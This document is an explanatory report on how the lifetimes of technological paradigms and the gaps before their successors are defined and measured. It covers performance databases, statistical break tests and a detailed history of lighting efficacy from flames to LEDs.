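# How Long Technological Paradigms Last and How Long Their Successors Take

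## What a technological paradigm is and which of its durations can be measured

A technological paradigm is a family of designs that do the same job by the same working principle and that engineers improve step by step. Filament lamps are one example, since they all make light by heating a thin thread until it glows, and piston steam engines are another. Improvement can continue for decades before it slows or stops, and sometimes a different principle then takes over the job, as the light-emitting diode took over from the filament. Economists and historians have long tried to establish how many years this improvement lasts and how many more pass before a replacement arrives. Their answers differ widely, partly because they use the same name for different durations.

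### Where the idea comes from

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi brought the word "paradigm" into the study of technology. He modelled the idea on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigm, the shared framework within which researchers choose their problems and recognise solutions. Dosi held that progress comes from technical and economic forces acting on each other. He was arguing against two simpler accounts of technical change: "demand-pull", in which firms adopt whichever of the available techniques the market wants, and "technology-push", which leaves out economic activity.

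Engineers work inside something similar. As restated in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009), a technological paradigm includes a body of practice, an imperfect understanding of why the practice works, a view of what users want, and a set of hunches about which improvements are worth trying. In microelectronics, the main hunch was that circuits should be made smaller.

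Improvement then follows a path called a technological trajectory. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, describe it as the gradual realisation of the opportunities in a paradigm. An observer can in principle measure it through a product's main characteristics, such as an aeroplane's speed, range and take-off weight. They expect the path to keep its direction when input prices change, and to break when the underlying knowledge changes. One can therefore look for a paradigm's duration in data. This requires a performance metric, the number people use to judge progress (such as lumens of light per watt), and a rule for dating the break.

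A new paradigm can change what counts as progress, which affects the choice of metric. Dosi and Nelson use the example of electronic valves, the glass tubes that controlled current before the transistor. Valve engineers worked on heat loss, vacuum, size and reliability. Once solid-state components arrived, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation far more. A chart of heat loss would therefore be a poor way to track the succession. It is better to use a metric tied to the job, such as calculations per second per dollar, because it can be measured for both the old devices and the new ones.

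Paradigms also differ in scale. Dosi's are narrow, such as semiconductors or the internal combustion engine. The economist Carlota Perez uses "techno-economic paradigm" for a whole group of these, such as everything that grew up around electricity. If one of her paradigms lasts half a century, that is not evidence of how long a narrow one like the internal combustion engine lasts.

Devendra Sahal reached a closely related idea in *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981), starting from the artefact. His "technological guidepost" is a basic design with a few essential features that stay fixed while engineers add many small innovations. As AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) explains it, progress stops when engineers have reached the best possible version of the guidepost, and restarts when a new guidepost appears. Cimoli and Dosi think such terms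 overlap so heavily that the names hardly matter. But drug research, at least, has a paradigm without a guidepost. Its researchers share methods and bodies of knowledge, which is enough for a paradigm in Dosi's sense, though two drugs for the same disease may have quite different molecular structures and so share no basic design.

The third source is the S-curve, which the management consultant Richard Foster popularised in 1986. Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms put into improving it. The curve starts nearly flat because many early experiments fail. It steepens once firms can exploit what they have learned, and flattens again as the technology nears physical or architectural limits. The horizontal axis is effort, so the curve alone does not show how many years each stage lasts, and a firm that doubles its research budget may move through the stages faster.

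*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic objection. If the curve gets its shape from firms exploring first and exploiting later, then it depends partly on their choices and shouldn't be treated as a fact of nature. The book compares two electric-car companies that bet on the same lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place built its business around the batteries of the day, with stations where drivers could swap empty batteries for full ones. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla kept developing the battery while selling luxury cars, and between 2010 and 2018 the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90%. Anyone judging the paradigm by Better Place would have declared it over far too early. This is only one pair of companies, but it is reason enough to measure durations across a whole industry.

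The same literature uses another S-curve that is easy to mistake for Foster's. It shows how a technology's share of a market, or of potential users, changes over time. A technology can be flat on Foster's curve and still be climbing steeply on this one, because people keep buying products that have stopped improving.

### One succession, many durations

An invented example shows the differences. An old technology improves quickly from year 0 to year 30 and then stalls. An inventor patents its successor in year 10, and a company starts selling it in year 20, but it performs poorly and doesn't begin to improve quickly until year 38. It overtakes the old technology on the metric in year 40 and reaches 10% of the market in year 45 and 90% in year 70.

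| Duration | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-gain period (old technology) | Rapid improvement begins, year 0 | Improvement stalls, year 30 | 30 years |
| Plateau (best performance of any technology) | Improvement stalls, year 30 | Successor overtakes, year 40 | 10 years |
| Successor gap | Old technology's fast gains end, year 30 | Successor's fast gains begin, year 38 | 8 years |
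| Gestation time | Patent or first demonstration, year 10 | First commercial product, year 20 | 10 years |
| Formative phase | First commercial product, year 20 | 2.5% of potential users, about year 37 | About 17 years |
| Time to crossover | First commercial product, year 20 | Successor first beats the old technology, year 40 | 20 years |
| Turnover time (Δt) | 10% of the market, year 45 | 90% of the market, year 70 | 25 years |

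Only the year-37 figure depends on assumptions. It comes from extrapolating the takeover backwards along the symmetrical S-curve that researchers usually fit to market shares, and from treating market share as the share of potential users.

How long the old technology lasted depends on what counts as lasting. It improved for 30 years and was the best available for 40. It kept more than half the market until about year 57 and more than a tenth until year 70. The range is wider for the successor, which took the lead two years after its fast gains began but needed 60 years to get from patent to 90% of the market. An engineer could correctly quote the first figure and an economic historian the second.

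Some of these intervals are less definite than the table suggests. The length of the plateau, for example, depends on which record is used. The plateau that starts in year 30 never ends in the old technology's own record, but it ends at the crossover in the record of the best performance by any technology. An observer in year 35 could say only that it had lasted at least five years. Statisticians call a duration censored when the record stops before the duration does. Censored durations are common in real records. In a series that AI Impacts took from Sahal's book, the average fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and was still flat when the data ended in 1970, so the plateau lasted at least 30 years.

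Progress can also plateau before a working principle is exhausted. AI Impacts lists several possible causes of such plateaus, including cheaper fuel, which weakens the case for building efficient tractors, and the Second World War, which moved researchers to other problems. Some stalled technologies recover. The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing a current through a gas, stagnated for years and lost their technical lead to arc-discharge lamps. A substantial improvement restored their lead after almost 20 years, so anyone who had dated the end of gas discharge to the middle of the stall would have been wrong.

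The successor gap measures in years what textbooks usually show only in diagrams. In The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve*, a break between one curve and the next represents a radical change of technology, and the curves overlap where elements of the old technology carry over. The gap can be negative. If the successor in the invented example had begun its fast gains in year 24, while the old technology was still improving, the gap would have been minus six years, and the best performance on record might never have paused.

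Gestation time and the formative phase both fall in a successor's slow early life, when it hardly appears in a record of best performance. In *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2016) define the formative phase as the time from the first product that led to a continuing series, rather than a one-off sale, to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. By that definition, the formative phases of 16 energy technologies averaged 22 years. The average rose to 75 years when they used the earliest defensible start for each technology, such as a first prototype, and the latest defensible end.

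The two calculations apply different rules to the same technologies. The figure for wind power rose from 15 years to 115 because inventors built the first machines in the 1890s, almost a century before serial production began in Denmark. Under the stricter rule, most of that century counts as gestation or false starts. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, deliberately combine the stages and measure the whole time from invention to widespread commercial use, so their figures are not directly comparable with Bento and Wilson's 22 years.

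Estimates of turnover time also depend on whether analysts count sales or equipment in use. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) illustrates this with the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. When regulation introduced it, every new car sold had one in less than a year. But because old cars stayed on the road, converters took ten years to reach 80% of the American fleet and 20 years to reach 98%. Grubler and colleagues prefer to count equipment in use, and criticize analysts for often using whichever series is available.

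### Base rates and reference classes

Once durations are defined the same way in every case, a forecaster can use them as a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past or how long it has usually taken. The past cases used to calculate the base rate are called the reference class. For example, to estimate how long a new energy technology will stay in its formative phase, a forecaster could start with Bento and Wilson's average of 22 years and then adjust for whatever is unusual about that technology.

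The 22-year average depends on which technologies are included. The stationary steam engine took 85 years, and without it the average drops to about 18. Three others (jet aircraft, nuclear power and a method of oil refining called fluid catalytic cracking) emerged around the Second World War, with military customers who cared little about price, and took eight years on average. A forecaster who compares a new technology to these wartime programmes will start from a much lower figure than one who compares it to steam, and the data cannot show which comparison is right. All 16 technologies were included because they reached a mass market, so the average leaves out inventions that never got past the formative phase.

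Hand-picked cases cause a similar problem in research on sudden jumps in technological progress. AI Impacts (2015) chose historical trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps, so it warns that the frequency of jumps in its collection is at best a loose upper bound on their frequency in similar trends.

AI Impacts does this work to forecast AI, as Grace (2020) states in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The technology in question is deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are deep learning networks that learn from vast amounts of text by predicting what comes next. People usually say that deep learning began driving AI between 2010 and 2012, so its run so far is a censored duration of about 14 to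 16 years.

It is hard to tell from the trend in AI progress how much longer it will last. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) find that many measures of AI progress have grown exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods, but a steady curve looks much the same one year before it bends as it did ten years before. Dosi and Nelson argue more generally that extrapolating a trajectory reduces uncertainty but does not turn it into calculable odds. Forecasters can look outside the trend and check their estimates against the histories of other technologies. The length of any pause matters as well as its date. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* argues that a plateau would draw political attention away from AI, leaving governments badly prepared if fast progress resumed.

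## How performance records are built and how paradigm boundaries are drawn in them

The histories of other technologies survive mostly as tables with one performance figure per year or decade. A few research groups assembled most of these tables, mainly to study how fast technologies improve and whether that speed is predictable. To use the same tables to measure how long a paradigm lasts, an analyst has to decide where in each record one paradigm ends and the next begins.

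### The main collections

The best-known cost records come from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took most of their 66 cost series from it. Each series gives a product's unit cost in successive years, and the products range from transistors to beer. The compilers mainly took whatever data they could find, so the collection is lopsided, with chemicals and metals, such as polystyrene and aluminium, making up 43 of the 66 series.

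Farmer and Lafond describe these costs with a generalised form of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its simplest version, the cost at time t is

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

where p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. For a metric that rises as the technology improves, the same formula has a positive rate, usually written k. The time performance takes to double, or cost to halve, is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the size of the rate. The rate for solar panels is −0.10, so their cost halves about every seven years. The rate for transistors is −0.50, which means halving about every 17 months.

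These rates are exponents, although people often quote them as percentages. At low rates this makes little difference, since a k of 0.10 is a gain of 10.5% a year. But a k of 0.65, usually quoted as 65%, means performance rises by about 92% a year.

In 53 of the 66 series, costs fell at a statistically significant rate. The slowest decline was for carbon black, a pigment and rubber additive, at about 0.01 a year. The fastest was for DNA sequencing, at 0.84, so its costs halved every ten months. Farmer and Lafond dropped the other 13 series from their analysis, including crude oil, which showed no clear trend, and American nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

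A second collection comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and mostly tracks technical performance. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, analysed 28 "technological domains", each a set of artefacts that perform one function using one body of knowledge. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the data and added two domains, permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The metrics include watts per kilogram for combustion engines and transistors per chip for processors. Hybrid corn improved most slowly, at a rate of 0.012 a year (doubling in about 58 years), and optical telecommunication improved fastest, at 0.651 (doubling in about 13 months).

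The two collections overlap enough for a few comparisons. For solar power the rates nearly agree, at 0.10 and 0.095, as they should, because watts per dollar is the inverse of dollars per watt. For hard disks the rates differ, with cost falling at 0.58 a year and the amount of data stored per cubic centimetre rising at only 0.32. An analyst who switched between these two measures partway through a history of magnetic storage would introduce a change of pace that never happened.

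A related problem with cost data is that the product itself changes. Electricity is a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any year, although making electricity cleaner and safer has added to its cost. A television set from 1970 is much better than one from 1950, but a price series misses most of that improvement.

Many technologies, including most of software and clinical medicine, have no long series of performance measurements. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate improvement rates instead. American patents used to carry codes from two classification systems, one American and one international. Singh and colleagues paired every class in one system with every class in the other and looked for patents that belonged to both classes. The American class for internal-combustion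 engines held 62,113 patents, the corresponding international class held 35,318, and 20,575 patents were in both, so this pair became a domain. The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards shared two patents, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance, so they did not become a domain. Pairs with at least 100 patents gave 1,757 domains, which covered 97% of the patents in the study, all American and granted from 1976 to 2015.

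Singh and colleagues then measured how central each domain's patents are in the citation network, meaning how often a patent lies on a chain of citations connecting other patents. In the 30 domains with measured performance, technologies with more central patents tend to improve faster. They fitted an equation to that relationship and applied it to all 1,757 domains. The estimated improvement rates averaged 19% a year, and 83% of domains were below 25%. The estimates ranged from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages client-server networks. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the range in the final version was 2% to 216%, with a different software domain at the top.

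| Collection | What it records | Coverage | Yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond | Cost or price per unit | 66 technologies, 8 to 79 years each | Falls of about 0.01 to 0.84 in the 53 that clearly improved |
| Triulzi and Magee | Technical performance, sometimes per dollar | 30 domains, 5 to 35 data points each, between 1858 and 2015 | Gains of 0.012 to 0.651 |
| Singh and colleagues | Estimates from patent citations | 1,757 domains, patents granted 1976 to 2015 | Gains of 0.019 to 2.288 |

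The patent estimates are good for comparing broad groups of technologies but much less reliable for any single technology. Triulzi and Magee list the measured rate for each of their 30 domains beside an estimate from a closely related patent measure. The estimate for electronic computation is 1.02, about three times the measured rate of 0.33. The estimate for aircraft is 0.059, about half the measured rate of 0.122. The method also produces one constant rate per domain, with no start or end date, so it can't be used to determine how long a paradigm lasted.

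### What a steady exponential can hide

Magee and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted performance over time well in all 28 domains they studied. Singh and colleagues conclude from this and similar evidence that improvement rates are roughly constant over the long term, and that S-curves are short stretches of a noisy exponential. They argue that the flattening reported in earlier case studies was confined to particular firms or did not last. If they are right, paradigms may seem to have no end to measure.

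A domain can contain several paradigms. The MIT aircraft record runs from 1926 to 1975 and measures the number of passengers a plane carries multiplied by its speed. On a logarithmic scale, its 12 points lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The same line fits the whole period, even though airlines went from piston engines and propellers to jets during those years.

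The MIT researchers do not always combine paradigms in this way. They separate filament lamps from light-emitting diodes, and electrical from optical telecommunication. But they treat electronic computation from 1943 to 2007 as a single record covering valves, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. The rate for one domain may therefore describe a single working principle, while the rate for another covers three successive ones.

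Only a large interruption spoils a fit of this kind. Suppose one paradigm improves at a rate of 0.14 a year for 20 years, nothing improves for the next five, and a successor then improves at 0.14 for another 15. A straight line still accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm of performance, even though performance stood still for an eighth of the record and the working principle changed.

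The usual ways of calculating a rate hide even more. Farmer and Lafond average the yearly changes in log cost, and as they point out, everything between the first and last observations cancels. A technology that improved steadily and one that stalled for a decade get the same rate if they start and finish at the same costs. Triulzi and Magee fit a line only through record-breaking observations, so a plateau contributes no points. When a series is long enough, they also leave out the years before 1976 to match their patent data.

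Many of the longest records have few data points. The filament lamp record has nine between 1883 and 1990, and the electrical telecommunication record has ten between 1858 and 1983. A ten-year plateau could fit between two neighbouring points in either record.

The two collections give very different rates of improvement for DNA sequencing. In the MIT record, from 1970 to 2004, the number of base pairs sequenced per dollar doubled about every 2.4 years. In Farmer and Lafond's series, which starts in 2001, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome halved every ten months. Around 2008, the large sequencing centres moved from the older Sanger method to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. A single trend line from 1970 to the 2010s would give a rate between the two, which would be wrong for both methods.

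The exponential is still useful for forecasting. Farmer and Lafond tested it by forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead as if from past dates, and the errors grew with distance about as their model implied. They acknowledge that some of their series contain clear changes of trend, but find these too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this. Forecasters still rely on such trends. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), for example, uses Moore's law as its main method, alongside the experience curve, which links cost to cumulative production. Cost forecasters may not need to know which working principle continues the trend, but anyone measuring a paradigm's lifetime does.

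### Why short records of survivors reveal little about lifetimes

Half of Farmer and Lafond's 66 series contain 16 years of data or fewer, and only eight contain more than 30. Series often end for reasons unrelated to the technology. Most of the chemical series end around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. If a chemical was still getting cheaper in 1972, its fast-gain period is a censored duration. Averaging such durations as though they were complete would mostly measure when the sources were published.

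Records also start late. Solar cells powered a satellite in 1958, but Farmer and Lafond's solar series begins in 1980. Counting only the years in the series would leave out the first 22 years of practical use, when the price fell a long way.

Like Bento and Wilson's sample, these collections mostly leave out failures, and Triulzi and Magee's deliberately favours long series from credible sources. Farmer and Lafond then removed technologies without significant improvement. This is sensible for studying rates, but it is more likely to exclude a technology that improved briefly and stalled than one that kept improving. The technologies most informative about short lifetimes are therefore the most likely to be missing.

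### Boundaries by working principle

One way to find where a paradigm begins and ends is to look at how the device works before looking at its performance data. Sood and Tellis did this in 2005. Their paper *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (*Journal of Marketing*) separates three kinds of innovation. A platform innovation introduces a new scientific principle, as when the compact disc stored data with laser optics instead of magnetism. A component innovation changes the parts or materials but keeps the principle, as in the move from magnetic tape to the floppy disk. A design innovation rearranges the components, as when manufacturers made floppy disks smaller. Only a platform innovation starts a new technology in their data, and it corresponds to what this report calls a new paradigm.

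Sood and Tellis set the boundaries between technologies before they looked at the shape of progress. If an analyst instead defines a new technology as whatever begins a new S-curve, every technology will have exactly one S-curve, and no evidence could show otherwise.

Classifying technologies by principle also has a weakness, because someone must decide how much two principles must differ to count as separate. Sood and Tellis treat gas-discharge and arc-discharge lamps as separate technologies, although both send a current through a gas. An analyst who merged them for that reason would get one technology with a longer life and fewer interruptions from the same measurements.

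### Boundaries by visible plateau

The simplest alternative is to look at a chart and mark where progress stops. AI Impacts did this by eye for its collection of plateaus, without statistical analysis. The method requires no engineering knowledge and works on almost any record. But it assumes that a stall marks the end of a paradigm, and Sood and Tellis found that it often doesn't.

Sood and Tellis (2004) examined 23 technologies in a working paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*. Their later journal article covers 14 technologies from four markets. They could test the shape of progress for 13 of the 14, and a single S-curve fitted only four. More often, performance hardly changed for years, jumped, and then hardly changed again. Because they had separated the technologies by scientific principle, these jumps and plateaus occurred within paradigms.

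For nine technologies in their data, the full records average 23.1 years, while the first S-shaped stretches, which end at the first plateau, average 16. An analyst who stopped at the first plateau would therefore have underestimated the average lifetime by about seven years, or almost a third. Even the full record gives only a minimum lifetime for any technology that was still improving when the data ended.

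The median length of Farmer and Lafond's cost series is also sixteen years. If their technologies progressed like those Sood and Tellis studied, about half the series would be too short to extend past a typical first plateau.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) found the same unevenness on a much larger scale, using about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They identified advances with an explicit rule instead of by eye. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they took the level that the best 1% of each year's products reached, and set the frontier at the highest such level so far. A year counted as an advance if the frontier had risen by more than about 26% since the previous year with enough data. They treated consecutive years of advance as one episode.

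M'Hamdi and Jeong analyzed 29 capabilities in detail and found that 77.8% of episodes lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the improvement on average. This supports the staircase picture, but the shares depend on how advances and episodes are defined. A component that improved by 20% every year would never register an advance, while one that improved by 30% every year would register one long episode. Any year with too little data also cuts an episode short.

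Because progress within a paradigm is so uneven, a fixed waiting period, such as ten years without a record, may not reliably show that the paradigm is over. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied record-breaking in nine datasets, including superconductors, AI benchmarks and Formula One lap speeds, and counted the attempts between one record and the next. Most attempts fell within a few very long stretches without a record. The longer a field had already gone without a record, the longer it was likely to continue without one.

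They reproduce this pattern with a simple model in which each attempt is either a wholly new solution or a small change to the best existing one. Long stalls appear even though the mix of the two never changes and no principle is ever exhausted. For waits that are short compared with the field's whole history, the model gives roughly even odds that a stall will last as long again as it already has. The model measures stalls in attempts, so their lengths do not translate directly into years. It does show that a long plateau can occur and end without any change in how people search.

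### Boundaries by statistical test

A break test searches a record for dates at which its trend changed. The standard method comes from the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, and researchers use it on all sorts of series. *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One* (2026), which looks for changes in how evenly matched the sport is, writes the model as

y(t) = αⱼ + βⱼ · t + u(t)

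The index j numbers the segments between breaks. Each segment has its own level α and slope β, and u is noise. For a technology, y would be the logarithm of the performance metric, so each slope is a rate of improvement and a slope near zero is a plateau. The analyst does not need to know the number or timing of the breaks in advance.

The analyst first sets a minimum segment length, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. *Unified Container Shipping Industry Data From 1966* (2022) requires each segment to cover at least 10% of the sample and allows up to four breaks. For a record with 16 yearly observations, 10% is less than two years, so a minimum of five years is more reasonable.

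The analyst next tries every permitted way of cutting the record. With a five-year minimum, there are seven places to put a single break and three ways to place two, and a third break will not fit. Together with the uncut record, that makes 11 candidates. For each one, the analyst fits a separate line to every segment and adds up the squared distances between the lines and the data. Among candidates with the same number of breaks, the analyst chooses the one with the smallest total. Long records have far too many candidates to check one by one, so analysts use an algorithm that can find the best cut without checking them all.

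The last step is to choose the number of breaks. Extra breaks almost always improve the fit, even when they only follow the noise, so the analyst has to penalize them. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026), which dates shifts in New Zealand car registrations, uses the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that weighs closeness of fit against the number of quantities estimated. Each new break adds a level, a slope and a date to estimate. On a 16-year record, a break has to reduce the total squared error by about 40% to be included. On Farmer and Lafond's longest series, 79 years of American milk costs, about 15% would be enough. The test therefore misses moderate changes of pace in short series, which make up most of the collection.

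Analysts also choose whether the lines before and after a break must meet. The Formula One equation allows a gap between them, which suits a successor that arrives with a sudden jump in performance. *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (2025) requires the lines to meet, which better suits a technology that gradually runs out of improvements. The two versions can put the break in different years.

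Shocks to technology costs also seem to accumulate, which is a harder problem. Farmer and Lafond get better forecasts by treating log cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost starts from the last year's and later years don't automatically make up for a bad one. A random walk can wander away from a straight line for years and look as if its trend had broken. One remedy is to test the yearly changes in log cost for shifts in their average, which in this model is the rate of improvement.

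A rough calculation shows how long a stall must last to stand out from noise. Farmer and Lafond find that faster-improving technologies also have noisier costs. By their fitted relationship, a technology that improves at 0.14 a year typically strays from that rate by about 0.13 in any one year. Over two years, these shocks add up to about 0.18 and a standstill forgoes 0.28 of expected progress, so the stall is hard to tell from chance. Over five years, the shocks add up to about 0.28 and a standstill forgoes 0.70, so the stall is much easier to see. The real contrast is weaker, because Farmer and Lafond also find that bad years tend to follow bad years.

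A break in a technology's performance record does not show what caused it. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* treats its own break dates as descriptive and not as proof of what caused the shifts. An analyst still has to find out which devices set the records before and after the break and how they worked. A paradigm can also change without a clear break. The change from propellers to jets affected the trend in the aircraft record so little that a search for changes in slope could easily miss it.

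## Lighting from candles to LEDs

Artificial light has one of the longest performance records of any technology. Tsao, Waide and Saunders point out in *The World's Appetite for Light* (2008) that light is easier to define and estimate than what people get from other uses of energy, such as transport. Light is measured in lumens, which weight it by the human eye's sensitivity to each colour. A wax candle emits about 13 lumens and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700. The usual performance metric for lighting is efficacy, the number of lumens a lamp emits per watt it uses.

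Most of the early figures come from the economist William Nordhaus, who compared light sources from the wood fire onwards in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he made some of the measurements himself, burning 9 kg of wood and then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and recording the light with a Minolta meter. HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now* gives several of his results, from 0.00235 lumens per watt for an open fire to about 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992. AIER, an American economic research institute, puts the gain between 1800 and 1992 at 900-fold, or about 3.5% a year.

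For that comparison, Nordhaus counted the energy in a candle's fuel but, for an electric lamp, only the electricity it used, which took a larger amount of fuel energy to generate. Tsao and colleagues assume that the modern American grid delivers 0.316 units of electricity for each unit of fuel energy. On that basis, the gain since 1800 shrinks from 900-fold to about 285-fold, or roughly 3% a year.

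The oldest figures are also rough. Tsao and colleagues' estimate for candlelit Britain in 1700, converted back to fuel energy, is about 0.027 lumens per watt. Nordhaus gives 0.076 for a tallow candle, almost three times as much.

### Flames

Candles, oil lamps, kerosene lamps and early gas burners all make light from tiny particles of soot that form inside the flame and glow yellow in the heat. Little of the fuel's energy becomes visible light, because most of it leaves in hot gas and the soot radiates mainly infrared. If a paradigm is defined by its working principle, these four are one paradigm with different fuels, although histories of lighting usually treat them separately.

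Nordhaus's figures show no improvement in the tallow candle, made from animal fat, between 1800 and 1830. Oil lamps did improve. In 1780 the Swiss inventor Aimé Argand designed a burner with a hollow wick that drew air up through the middle of the flame. Nordhaus gives about 0.06 lumens per watt for a simple sesame-oil lamp and 0.13 for the whale-oil lamps of 1815 to 1845.

Town gas, made by heating coal and piped to buildings, started at about the same level, 0.13 in 1827, and reached 0.25 by around 1880. Better burners contributed a little. Figures from Louis Bell's *The Art of Illumination* (1912), reproduced on the hobbyist website PRC68, show that an Argand gas burner used 4.8 cubic feet of gas an hour to give as much light as a plain "bat-wing" burner gave from 5.5.

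Kerosene, a petroleum product, never caught up with gas. Kerosene lamps gave about 0.05 lumens per watt in an 1855 test and 0.16 by around 1880. They sold anyway because they were portable and needed no pipes. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) finds that kerosene made light affordable for poorer British households from the 1860s but never had more than a fifth of the market.

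Efficacy grew about 1.5% a year from the tallow candle of 1800 to the gas flame of 1880, only slightly faster than hybrid corn improved, which was the slowest of the MIT domains.

### The filament and the gas mantle

An electric current heats a lamp's filament until it glows. A hotter filament emits a larger share of its radiation as visible light, so the lamp's efficacy depends on how hot the filament can run before it evaporates. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States demonstrated practical carbon filaments in 1879. Nordhaus gives 2.6 lumens per watt for Edison's lamp of 1883 and 3.7 for the carbon lamps of 1900.

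Manufacturers then changed the filament material. Around 1910, an ordinary carbon filament needed at least 3.1 watts per candlepower, while a tantalum filament needed 2 and a tungsten filament 1.25. From 1913 manufacturers also filled bulbs with gas, which slowed the filament's evaporation and let it run hotter. By 1920 the tungsten bulb gave 11.8 lumens per watt.

The efficiency of tungsten bulbs barely improved after 1920. Nordhaus puts it at about 12 lumens per watt in 1980, less than 2% higher than 60 years earlier. Even at its melting point of about 3,400°C, tungsten would give only around 50 lumens per watt, and a bulb running near that temperature would soon fail.

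Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, treat the tungsten filament as a new component within a single technology, incandescence. By their rule, the filament lamp had one period of fast gains, lasting about 40 years from 1880 to 1920, during which efficacy grew at about 0.04 a year. Treating carbon and tungsten filaments as separate technologies would give two such periods, of about 20 and 13 years.

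Gas lighting improved sharply in the same decades. In 1885 the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach patented the gas mantle, a fabric hood soaked in metal salts. The fabric burns away at first use, leaving a brittle mesh of metal oxides that glows white in the flame and wastes less energy on infrared than soot does, though the flame's temperature still limits its brightness. Early mantles sold poorly, but in 1891 Welsbach found a better mixture, mostly thorium oxide with about 1% cerium oxide. Nordhaus puts the mantle's efficiency at 0.59 lumens per watt at first and 0.87 by 1916, three and a half times that of the gas flame in 1880.

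Fouquet and Pearson describe the gas mantle as the gas industry's reaction to the threat from electricity. That fits its marketing better than its invention, since Welsbach developed the mantle from his research on rare-earth elements.

In 1883, a filament lamp already gave ten times as much light as a gas flame per watt supplied to the lamp. But power stations in 1900 turned only about 5% of their coal's energy into electricity, so a carbon-filament lamp gave about 0.19 lumens per watt of coal, a third of what a gas mantle gave per watt of gas. By 1920, with tungsten filaments and power stations at roughly 9% efficiency, electric light gave about 1.1 lumens per watt of coal, slightly more than the mantle gave per watt of gas. This rough calculation favors gas because it ignores the energy lost in making gas from coal, but it helps explain why gas lighting survived for 40 years after Edison's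 lamp.

The filament later had a smaller revival with halogen bulbs, which General Electric developed in the 1950s. These bulbs contain a trace of iodine or bromine that carries evaporated tungsten back to the filament, so the filament can run hotter. A typical halogen bulb gives about 20 lumens per watt, according to the IEA's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026).

### The fluorescent tube

In a fluorescent tube, an electric current makes low-pressure mercury vapour give off ultraviolet light. A powder on the inside of the glass, called a phosphor, absorbs the ultraviolet and emits visible light. Each ultraviolet photon carries about twice the energy of the visible photon that replaces it, and the difference becomes heat. This loss is the main limit on the tube's efficacy.

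General Electric began selling fluorescent tubes in 1938. Early ones gave roughly 35 lumens per watt, about three times as much as a filament bulb, and the best reached about 100 in the 1990s. The tube's fast gains began 18 years after the filament bulb's had ended. Sodium lamps had arrived in 1932, but their deep yellow light suited streets, not homes.

Sood and Tellis observed that filament lamps still dominated sales more than 70 years after the tube's launch, even though the lamps had lost their technical lead. Compact fluorescent bulbs fit ordinary sockets and were about five times as efficient as filament bulbs, yet Fouquet and Pearson note that consumers adopted them more slowly than expected.

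### The LED and the wait for blue

A light-emitting diode (LED) is a small piece of semiconductor. When a current passes through it, electrons drop from a higher energy level to a lower one and release the difference as light. The size of the drop depends on the material and determines the colour. An LED does not have to be hot to produce light, so it is not subject to the limits on flames and filaments.

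Nick Holonyak demonstrated a visible red LED at General Electric in 1962. Red LEDs soon went on sale as indicator lights and calculator displays, but a white lamp needs blue light, which requires a material whose electrons release more energy. The best candidate was gallium nitride. Researchers struggled for years to grow good crystals of it, and then to produce the positively doped layer that a diode needs. Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano solved both problems in Japan in the late 1980s. Shuji Nakamura, at the Japanese company Nichia, produced a bright blue LED in 1993. In 1996 Nichia began selling a white LED, made by coating a blue one with a phosphor that turned part of the blue light yellow, so that the mixture looked white.

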